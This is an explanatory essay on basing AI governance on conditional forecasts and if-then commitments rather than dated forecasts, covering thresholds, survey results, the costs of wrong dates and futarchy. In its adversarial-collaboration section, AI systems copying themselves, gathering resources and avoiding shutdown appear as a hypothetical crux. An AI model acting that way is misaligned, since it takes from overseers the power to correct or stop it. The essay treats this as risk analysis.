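# Conditional and Dated Forecasts as a Basis for AI Governance

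## What conditional and dated forecasts say

AI governance consists of the laws, company policies and international agreements meant to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. It relies on forecasts because it has to deal with capabilities that AI systems may acquire in the future. A dated forecast gives the probability that something happens by a given time, whatever else happens. A conditional forecast gives the probability that one thing happens if another does. Policy can follow either pattern. A legislature might prepare for a dangerous capability because it expects that capability by 2028, or pass a rule that takes effect once somebody observes the capability, whenever that happens.

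Rules that take effect only once something is observed mostly concern frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term in that loose sense in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed figure for model size or computing power, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. A capability evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. A safeguard is a measure that reduces the risk from a model, such as a filter against dangerous requests, monitoring of its use, or protection against theft.

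### Beliefs and decisions

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, the best-known case for tying AI policy to conditions, works through the example of a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. People can make several quite different statements about that ability. (The numbers that follow are invented.)

A forecaster might put the chance that some model has the ability by the end of 2028 at 40%, which is a dated forecast. The same forecaster might think that, if a model has it, the chance of a mass-casualty attack within a year is 2%. This is a conditional forecast, usually written P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X. A health ministry might decide now that, if evaluators report such a model, it will that day seek emergency powers over firms that sell synthetic DNA. This is a contingent plan, an advance decision about what to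 do if X happens, and the ministry may still change it. A developer might announce that it will not release a model with the ability until outside testers have tried and failed to extract the dangerous advice. This is an if-then commitment, a public promise or legal duty to respond in a stated way if somebody observes X.

The two forecasts are beliefs. Evidence counts for or against them, and a forecaster who learns something new should revise them. The plan and the commitment are decisions, which are neither true nor false. One can ask whether they are wise and whether the ministry or the developer carried them out. A developer that releases the model anyway has broken its commitment, not made a forecasting error.

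Conditional forecasts are easy to confuse with if-then commitments because both use "if". fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* expresses conditional forecasts as if/then statements about what an intervention would achieve. Bengio and colleagues define if-then commitments as agreements, frameworks or regulations that specify actions to take when predefined conditions are met. Moving from a forecast to a commitment requires a further judgement about harms and benefits. For example, a 2% chance of a mass-casualty attack is a reason to hold a model back only for someone who thinks the harm outweighs what the public would lose by waiting.

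Forecasts of either kind need exact wording. Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasters for decades, told a conference in June 2026 that experts like phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). Conditional forecasts need more wording than most because they must define both a condition and an outcome. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) gives an example. The condition is that OpenAI deploys a hypothetical GPT-7 with general access before June 1, 2028, without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people, anywhere in the world, by June 1, 2029, with access to the model as a substantial cause.

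So a conditional forecast can have dates all over it. What it leaves out is any claim about how likely the condition is.

Dated forecasts often contain a condition. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 as the year for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that outdoes strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that it would. Someone who held both views would see a 40% chance (half of 80%) of such a system by 2050, so without the condition, 2050 would no longer be their even-odds year.

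### How the two kinds of forecast combine

The law of total probability joins conditional forecasts to an overall estimate. Either X happens or it does not, so the chance of Y is the chance of getting Y by way of X plus the chance of getting Y without it:

P(Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) + P(Y|not X)P(not X)

Suppose two advisers are briefing a minister on the risk of a catastrophe. The first thinks some AI capability has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, and the second thinks it has an 80% chance. They agree about everything else, giving catastrophe a 5% chance if the capability arrives by then and a 0.1% chance if it does not.

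| | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the capability by 2030 | 10% | 80% |
| Catastrophe, with the capability | 5% × 10% = 0.50% | 5% × 80% = 4.00% |
| Catastrophe, without the capability | 0.1% × 90% = 0.09% | 0.1% × 20% = 0.02% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 0.59% | 4.02% |

The two advisers agree about how dangerous AI is, and the whole gap of 3.43 percentage points between their final figures comes from timing. A minister who hears only those figures will think that one adviser is nearly seven times as worried as the other, and may suppose that they disagree about the danger. If the minister asks what the government should do once the capability exists, the two advisers can give the same answer for the same reasons.

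The example was chosen to produce that result. Suppose two other advisers both give the capability a 50% chance, but one thinks catastrophe is 5% likely once it exists and the other thinks 0.5%. If both put the risk without the capability at 0.1% again, their overall figures are 2.55% and 0.30%. A rule that takes effect only when the capability appears would not resolve their disagreement, which is about whether the capability would justify a response. Even the first pair may disagree again if the response takes years to prepare, because someone must then decide whether to start paying for it now.

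Forecasters have produced real numbers of this type. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%. On the supposition that AI could match the top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the figure rose to 1.5%. Read as one person's views, those two numbers imply that the person gave the condition a chance of at most 20%, since 1.5% × 20% already uses up the whole 0.3%. (The medians of a group need not fit together so neatly, so this is a rough check.)

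Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The dated forecast was badly wrong, but this did not refute the conditional forecast. Anyone who still accepts the conditional forecast should raise their estimate from 0.3% to about 1.5%, even if they haven't changed their mind about what such a model makes possible. It is fair to question that forecast, though, because a test that AI passed years earlier than expected may be a weaker sign of danger than the experts supposed.

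The same experts also made forecasts conditional on policy. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, their median forecast of the annual risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also took measures against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) and the law required DNA-synthesis firms to screen customers and orders. The drop is not necessarily the effect of the measures, because a condition can be informative about an outcome without causing it. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) allows for this in its forecasting method.

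### The parts of a conditional policy

To turn a conditional forecast into policy, someone has to monitor an indicator, which is a quantity or a test result. The policy needs a threshold, the indicator value at which someone must decide or do something. In AI policy this is often a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. The policy also needs a response and a person or body to decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

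*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a case in which all of these were in place, OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. One indicator was a simulated attack on a company network, which the model completed in 2 of 10 attempts. The threshold was the level OpenAI calls High, and OpenAI itself judged that the model had reached it. The response was a set of deployment safeguards, a Trusted Access programme and a published account of the test results.

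Earlier that month the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's own policy had no threshold for cyber capability, so no earlier promise required the company to respond to the result by being careful with the model, though it could still choose to.

Other frameworks have had different gaps. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, xAI was the only developer to have named the tests it would use to track dangerous capabilities, but it had not settled the score thresholds for each response. Google DeepMind's framework, as Karnofsky described it in 2024, had thresholds but left the company to choose the safeguards case by case. OpenAI promised to halt development of a model past its Critical level until it had specified adequate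 safeguards, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that specifying safeguards is less than showing that they work.

Lawmakers have often chosen an indicator that is easy to measure instead of the one they care about. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a US executive order, no longer in force, set a reporting threshold ten times higher. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) treats both as proxies for capability. Regulators can establish how much computation a model's training took with less argument than whether the model can help build a weapon, but computation is a less direct measure of the danger.

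Who decides whether a threshold has been crossed gets less attention than it deserves. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that nobody can reliably confirm whether a developer's model has crossed one of its published thresholds, and that disagreement about this can block action, as it has in climate negotiations. Abaluck would take this judgment away from the developers. AI systems under a government agency or its contractor would examine each company's code and research notes and forecast the probability of disaster over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. The regulator would step in if the probability were high enough. The policy would still depend on prediction even though it waits for an observation, because the indicator it observes is itself a forecast.

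### Review or obligation

Some thresholds only prompt a review, in which the responsible body must look at the evidence and choose what to do. A trigger is a stricter rule that requires a specified response when a threshold is crossed. The version of OpenAI's framework that Karnofsky described contained a trigger, because it barred the release of any model that still scored above "medium" for risk after mitigation. Google DeepMind's framework of the same period was closer to a review, though it envisaged a hold on deployment or development if safeguards were not ready. When the wording is unclear, a threshold only prompts a review if the responsible body could decide to take no action after it is crossed and still comply with the policy.

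A policy can use both, with the review set to come first. For a government-led AI project, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends that staff report a capability while it is still well below the level that would force a pause. Flood planners in New Zealand arrived at a similar sequence for rising seas. In *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018), an early-warning signal comes first, then a decision point, then the level at which harm sets in. The planners use "trigger" slightly differently from the usage above. They apply it to the decision point, where crossing it starts the process of changing course but does not by itself fix the outcome.

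Mengesha and colleagues write that if-then commitments settle who acts and how "without needing to predict when", but they also say that such commitments only partly remove the need for prediction. Karnofsky expects a developer with such a commitment to estimate how many years remain before its models reach the threshold, so that it can hire staff and build safeguards in time. A policy may therefore depend on a guess about timing even if its text never mentions a year. Which parts of a commitment (the indicator, the threshold, the response and the body that decides) must work, and how well, before policy can do without a date?

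## The argument for basing policy on conditions

Five claims make up the case for tying AI policy to observations instead of dates.

1. Dated forecasts of AI are unreliable, and experts dispute them.
2. People who disagree about dates agree more about what should follow a given observation.
3. Acting on a wrong date is costly, whether the date is too early or too late.
4. Somebody can observe the condition in time.
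5. The people responsible will then carry out the response.

There is already evidence on the claims about unreliable dates, agreement and cost. Whether anyone can observe a condition in time depends on how the particular rule is designed, and whether the response follows depends on whether those responsible act. However bad dated forecasts turn out to be, a rule will fail if its test is poor or if a company drops it when it becomes expensive.

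### How dated forecasts of AI have fared

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

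Todd's own forecasts were among the bolder ones, but they were still too low. In 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Some of the largest forecasting errors concerned mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of that happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. The median expert in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey, was less pessimistic but still cautious, giving AI a 60% chance of solving such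 a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

Even forecasts for the same year were soon out of date. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked that panel to forecast the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, had already reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

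Some forecasts were too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has AI advancing from automating all coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. For instance, they had expected a score of 85% by mid-2025 on a standard test of fixing software, but the best model scored 74.5%. In July 2026 they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% of what they had predicted. The scenario was too cautious about revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, but by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

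A planner can correct for errors that run in a consistent direction, so dated forecasts can be useful despite a poor record. Todd thinks that anyone who had read company leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well. A minister who had moved all the superforecasters' dates earlier would have done better than one who used them unchanged. Lifland and Kokotajlo made a similar correction to their own forecast. When they stretched their timeline to fit the 65% pace, the leap to superintelligence moved from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

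The correction depends on the forecaster, though, since superforecasters' dates needed to be earlier and those of *AI 2027* needed to be later. It also assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. Todd attributes many of the early misses to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether a recent speed-up would continue, which it did. If progress slowed, the same correction would make forecasts worse.

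Correction helps less with the bigger milestones, because nobody can score those forecasts yet. The panel's median expert forecast for artificial general intelligence was 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival in 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance of arrival after 2065, all assuming it arrives before 2100. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

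Individual researchers' forecasts can be much further apart. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. These are different milestones, so the dates are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large enough that a law written to suit one researcher's forecast would look absurd to the other.

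The claim that dates are unreliable and disputed is therefore fairly well supported. But this is no reason to trust conditional forecasts more. Few of those can be checked yet, and they may turn out to be just as unreliable.

### Whether an observation would bring agreement

Karnofsky argues that people can adopt if-then commitments without agreeing on whether major AI risks are imminent. A commitment about weapons advice could be "an appealing compromise". Those who expect the dangerous ability soon would expect it to bring in strong safeguards soon, and those who expect it late or never would expect to pay for little more than testing. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.)

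On this account, the two sides can easily sign the same text because they disagree about how much they will have to give up under it. It is unclear whether the sceptics will still support the response when evaluators report the ability and signatories have to make those sacrifices.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* summarises the closest thing to a test, a joint project in April and May 2023 between people who disagreed. The organisers recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it would. They defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and people in the effective altruism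 movement had suggested the concerned participants, who were all domain experts.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. They argued in an online forum and on one-to-one calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. Their main task was to find cruxes, which were questions that would usually have an answer by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. For each candidate question, they estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it was.

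Neither side persuaded the other. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants did not attribute their changes to the discussion. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues calculate in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full account of the project, that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

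An average is a poor test of an if-then policy, even though this one appears to count against the idea that observations bring people together. It combines the case in which evaluators find the dangerous abilities with the case in which they don't. The sceptics thought the second far more likely, so their average movement was bound to be small. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. An if-then policy applies only when its condition holds, so it is more useful to know what each group would believe in that case.

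The table gives medians for some of the cruxes. With no condition attached, the medians were about 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics.

| If this happened by 2030 | Risk by 2100, concerned | Risk by 2100, sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% |
| AI, acting on its own, sways a democratic election | 20% | 1% |
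| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 40% | 0.2% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) | 2% | 0.1% |
| The US requires testing of AI before deployment | 21% | 0.1% |

If evaluators did find the dangerous abilities, the concerned group's estimate would be 25 times the sceptics', down from 250 times, entirely because the sceptics would raise theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics were mostly unmoved by theoretical arguments for AI risk but would respond to real demonstrations, which gives some support to Karnofsky's argument.

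The support is fragile. Participants also answered an almost identical question, spending about ten minutes on it instead of an hour, and the sceptics' median was 0.25% instead of 1%. Each group had 11 people, so one or two changes of mind can move a median a long way. The organisers also picked people who disagreed strongly, which makes this a harder test than a negotiation between ordinary legislators would be.

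The two groups also cared about different evidence. An accepted solution to alignment would remove most of the concerned group's worry but would not change the sceptics' views. For each group, the most informative question that would be answered before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Several familiar measures of progress, including faster US economic growth, were of little use to either group. A question about AI solving new mathematics problems also had little effect on their views, so the mathematical results of 2026 might have surprised both groups without bringing them much closer to agreement.

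Another difficulty, which Rosenberg and colleagues note, is that people may picture different events when they read the same condition. A worried participant who is asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down may imagine it holding off a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine something harmless that technically meets the definition. They could agree to a rule in advance and later find that they had understood its condition differently.

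Still, people can support the same response without agreeing on the probability. One sceptic in the project wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying and a 25% chance should lead to the same policy, since both were "too damn high". Whether people agree also depends on how drastic the response is. Suppose a safeguard is justified whenever the risk is above 0.5%. The typical sceptic, who puts the risk at 0.1%, would oppose it today but support it after the evaluators' finding, when the estimate would be 1%. A more drastic measure, justified only above 5%, would still divide the groups after the finding. (Both cut-offs are invented, and the example assumes that the measure would remove the risk entirely.) On these numbers, an observation could produce agreement on moderate measures but not on the most drastic ones.

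The concerned participants, at 25%, would want both measures already. They gain nothing from waiting for the finding except the sceptics' support.

The two groups also disagreed about what would happen after AI became highly capable. Both thought it very likely that AI would outdo humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median year for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of extinction or another severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were similar, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Many sceptics, then, accept that the capability is coming but think the danger will follow slowly. They may think a rule triggered by the capability itself would take effect centuries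 too early.

People who accept the same test result may still disagree about what it means. METR (2025) saw significant disagreement about how to interpret tests of AI's ability to do AI research, so it ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what they would expect to follow from several hypothetical scenarios.

People with different timelines can also agree on actions that need not wait for a test result or any other condition. Erdil puts the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. According to Patel, both thought that the difference was not huge and that the world needs a workable plan in either case. They also agreed that the US should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary.

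### What a wrong date costs

Starting a rule too early burdens developers and users with precautions that aren't needed yet, while starting it too late leaves people unprotected. For example, a safeguard timed to the biosecurity experts' forecast for the virology test would have arrived about five years after the model that passed the test.

The two mistakes need not be equally harmful, and this affects how accurate a forecast date has to be. In an invented example, a dangerous capability is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2036. Each year of precautions before it arrives causes a loss of 1 unit, and each year without precautions after it arrives causes a loss of 3. Under the last two rules in the table, precautions start one or two years after the capability arrives, because detecting it and responding take that long.

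| Rule | Cost if it arrives in 2028 | In 2032 | In 2036 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start in 2028 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Start in 2032 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 5.3 |
| Start in 2036 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Start one year after arrival | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Start two years after arrival | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The best fixed date is the earliest one, even though 2032 is the middle forecast. In general, if each year of starting too early causes a loss of *c* and each year of starting too late causes a loss of *L*, the best start date is when the chance that the capability has already arrived reaches *c*/(*c* + *L*). Here that is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. With the same ratio of losses, the best date under the expert panel's forecast for artificial general intelligence would be 2039, not the median year of 2050. A government that has to use a date can therefore allow for its uncertainty by choosing one earlier than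 the median forecast.

The conditional rule does better than any date if the response takes one year and worse than the best date if it takes two, with a break-even point of 16 months. If each unprotected year counts as a loss of 10 units instead of 3, the break-even point falls to about five months. So the more harm someone expects in the unprotected period after the capability arrives, the faster detection and response must be before they should prefer a condition to a date.

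The example leaves out the fact that nobody knows the real costs, and Karnofsky concedes that it is hard to tell in advance whether a particular risk outweighs the technology's benefits. The example also treats the danger as arriving at a definite moment. Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments suit sudden, preventable catastrophes and are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents.

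### Pausing now or pausing on a condition

People who think that even a few unprotected months could be disastrous tend to want immediate limits on AI development. Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, answered them that October in his essay *We're Not Ready*. He put the chance of transformative AI within a few years above 10%, and wrote that he would have the whole world pause immediately if it were up to him. But he was unsure whether a pause by only some developers would do any good, and he saw conditional commitments as a compromise that people with other views could accept.

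The main objection is that the compromise uses up time. In September 2024, Karnofsky expected voluntary commitments to come first, then industry standards, and then regulation, perhaps in about two years. He warned that if extremely dangerous capabilities came within a few years, the commitments might not be good enough to contain them. He added that the framework probably cannot be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

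Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, believes that without a slowdown there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Speaking as a private citizen, he wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can secure their research secrets and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Otherwise, China could steal the most advanced system, and the companies would lose the option of slowing down if their own models began to misbehave.

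Christiano's proposal also has a condition, but it determines when the pause ends. When the evidence is uncertain, a developer would therefore stay paused until it could show that its security was good enough, whereas an ordinary if-then commitment would let it continue until tests showed a problem. Karnofsky would narrow this difference with a buffer, requiring safeguards once tests suggest that a dangerous ability is near, though a wide enough buffer would amount to a pause now.

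Some advocates of immediate limits argue that the conditions have already come true. They propose "retroactive if-then commitments", under which developers would honour the promises that sensible people would have made a few years ago had they foreseen today's models. The virology test is an obvious candidate, because a model passed it within months of experts saying that such a result would make a deadly epidemic more likely. The proposal relies on hindsight, so its advocates can pick the conditions that came true, and nobody can check what people would have promised. Still, it is fair to ask anyone who proposes a new threshold why it would be harder to explain away than those that models have already passed.

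Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell have a broader worry about waiting for evidence, because calls for more proof helped delay regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. They want early AI rules to focus on producing evidence about the risks. Defenders of conditional policy can accept much of this. Somebody has to test models and report the results before any condition can take effect, so those duties must start immediately. On Karnofsky's account, even people who expect danger late, if ever, would be willing to pay for testing. The remaining dispute is about limits on development itself.

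Even a conditional policy needs rough dates for its preparations. Anthropic has said that its security and other safety teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of putting its next set of safeguards in place in time. Legislators face the same problem when they decide how soon to fund a testing agency.

The best argument for waiting may be political. Patel quotes the remark "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake" under the title of the Kokotajlo and Erdil conversation. A pause that most people think pointless may not last, and a clear demonstration of danger could convince people whom theory does not. But companies can also weaken promises they make in the meantime, as Anthropic did when it changed its own policy in 2026. And a demonstration strong enough to convince sceptics may itself be a disaster. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics'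 estimate of existential risk rose most, from 0.1% to 1.3%, when they supposed that AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events.

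## Why a conditional forecast may mislead about the effects of a policy

In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned participants' median estimate of existential risk fell from 25% to 21% when they supposed that the US required testing of AI before deployment. This drop of four percentage points may not be the effect they expected a testing law to have, because a country with such a law probably differs in other ways from one without it. Its government may be more competent, which would make the law look more effective than it is. Or the law may have been passed after an alarming accident, which would make it look less effective.

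### Observing a policy and imposing one

Statisticians distinguish P(Y|X), the probability of Y when somebody observes X, from P(Y|do(X)), the probability of Y when somebody brings X about. The "do" notation, which *Assumptions of IV Methods for Observational Epidemiology* (2010) explains for medical researchers, comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) points out that the two probabilities differ if nobody has allowed for a confounder, which is a cause that X and Y share.

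The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives a medical example in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025). People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, so a life insurer would be glad to learn that a customer's level is high. But people with high levels tend to be thinner, be richer and smoke less. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D might reduce the risk of death only a little.

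A conditional forecast can make a good policy look harmful. Suppose the world has a 30% chance of being dangerous and is otherwise safe. In 80% of dangerous worlds and 10% of safe ones, a legislature with some sense of the danger passes a law pausing AI development. The law cuts the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 20% in a dangerous world, and from 2% to 1% in a safe one. (These numbers are invented.) In 1,000 such worlds, the average results would be as follows.

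| | Dangerous worlds | Safe worlds | All worlds | Share with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 240, with 48 catastrophes | 70, with 0.7 | 310, with 48.7 | 15.7% |
| No law | 60, with 18 catastrophes | 630, with 12.6 | 690, with 30.6 | 4.4% |

A perfectly accurate forecaster would therefore give catastrophe a probability of 15.7% given the law and 4.4% given no law. A minister might conclude that the law more than triples the risk, although it lowers the risk in every world. The law looks harmful because 77% of the worlds with it are dangerous, compared with 9% of those without it.

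To find the effect of imposing the law, the forecaster has to keep the share of dangerous worlds at 30% whether or not there is a law. *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* gives the general formula, in which Z stands for the direct causes of X:

P(Y|do(X)) = the sum, over all values of Z, of P(Y|X, Z) × P(Z)

With the law, the risk would be 20% × 30% + 1% × 70% = 6.7%. Without it, the risk would be 30% × 30% + 2% × 70% = 10.4%. Imposing the law would therefore cut the risk by more than a third.

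Both pairs of numbers are correct, but they are useful to different people. A foreign insurer that hears the law has passed should raise its estimate of the risk from 7.9%, the average over all 1,000 worlds, to 15.7%. Legislators who have no evidence about which kind of world they are in should compare 6.7% with 10.4%.

An if-then rule requires both conditional and causal reasoning. When evaluators report that a model can help build a weapon, the regulator needs P(harm|finding) to know how worrying the report is. To choose a response, the regulator must compare P(harm|finding, do(response)) with P(harm|finding, do(no response)). A high P(harm|finding) shows that there is a problem, but the proposed response may do nothing to solve it.

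The formula works only if somebody can measure the confounder. The example has one confounder, and everybody knows its probability. A real legislature may act on secret briefings, lobbying or public fear, and a forecaster can't average over causes that nobody has recorded.

### Markets that choose policies

The same problem has produced a long argument about decision markets, in which people bet on what will follow from each of a decision maker's options. The economist Robin Hanson proposed them in 1999. His 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, show how they could advise on whether a troop movement would lead to war. Traders trade one contract that pays $1 if the troops move and another that pays $1 if the troops move and war follows. If the first costs 50 cents and the second 10 cents, the market's estimate of the chance of war given a troop movement is 10/50, or 20%. A second pair of contracts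 gives an estimate of the chance of war if the troops stay put, and the decision maker compares the two. A simpler design has one market for each option and refunds all bets on the options not chosen.

Futarchy is Hanson's proposal to govern using conditional forecasts. Voters and their representatives would choose a measure of national welfare, betting markets would estimate how each policy would affect it, and the policy with the best estimate would take effect. Hanson has also suggested smaller uses, such as choosing aid projects or deciding whether to replace a chief executive (Open Philanthropy, 2014).

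Dynomight objects that these markets estimate P(Y|X) when the decision maker needs P(Y|do(X)). Suppose traders think Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk, but have heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates Musk and wants to ruin him. If the chair fired Musk, traders would find the rumour more believable and expect the chair to damage the company in other ways too. They would therefore bet on a low share price if Musk is fired, even though they think firing him would help. Similarly, a market on the pause law would show 15.7% and 4.4%, and a futarchy would reject the law.

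This objection dates back to at least 2002, when Hanson's slides listed "decision selection bias" among the potential problems. A blogger called Anders_H also made it in 2015, in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*.

Dynomight uses an example with two coins to argue that conditional forecasts can mislead even if the decision maker promises to do whatever the market recommends, which would leave no room for hidden motives. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The coin with the higher price when trading ends is flipped. Its contracts pay $1 if it lands heads, and bets on the other coin are refunded.

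Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for coin B if they expect somebody to discover which kind it is before trading ends. Someone who buys a coin B contract for 90 cents gains 10 cents if it turns out to be the heads coin. If it turns out to be the tails coin, its price collapses, coin A is flipped instead and the buyer gets the 90 cents back. The expected profit is 5.9 cents, so the contract is worth more than 90 cents.

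Bolton Bailey set up this market on Manifold, a forecasting site, and traders soon pushed coin B to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices are biased but thinks the problem is avoidable. It arises only when new information comes out after traders set a price and before somebody makes the decision. In Bailey's market, the truth about coin B came out 24 hours before the close, so the final prices were sound. Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which, each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the truth about coin B comes out. Hanson agrees that coin B would be overpriced in this version right up to the decision.

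This second version can lead to seriously bad choices. If coin B had only a 45% chance of being the heads coin, traders would still break even on it at about 62 cents. An early close would then select coin B over a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

The Manifold article argues that the coin example is contrived, because real decision makers rarely know the exact odds or learn something decisive just before they choose. It compares the flaw to gerrymandering, a real problem that has not led people to give up on elections. The article also describes a market that chose Manifold's moves in rock-paper-scissors and won 4–3, though it says this is probably not a meaningful test.

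In AI policy, new information just before a decision is a realistic case, because if-then rules create Hanson's problematic order by design. Forecasters first estimate the effects of a response, evaluators later report a finding, and the response then follows. A forecast of catastrophe given an emergency pause is therefore partly a forecast of what evaluators will have found by then. Forecasters can remove this bias by including the finding in the condition, and comparing the finding followed by a pause with the finding followed by no pause. But if the rule is reliable, a pause always follows the finding, so nobody would ever learn whether the forecast for no pause was right.

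### The price of a better forecast

Hanson's preferred fix is to base the decision and the forecasts on the same information. He proposes that decision makers announce the time of the decision shortly beforehand, and that they either reveal what they know or trade on it themselves. If the timing is uncertain, he proposes a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options. This would solve the problem in the pause-law example, because traders who knew as much as the legislature would no longer learn anything from its vote.

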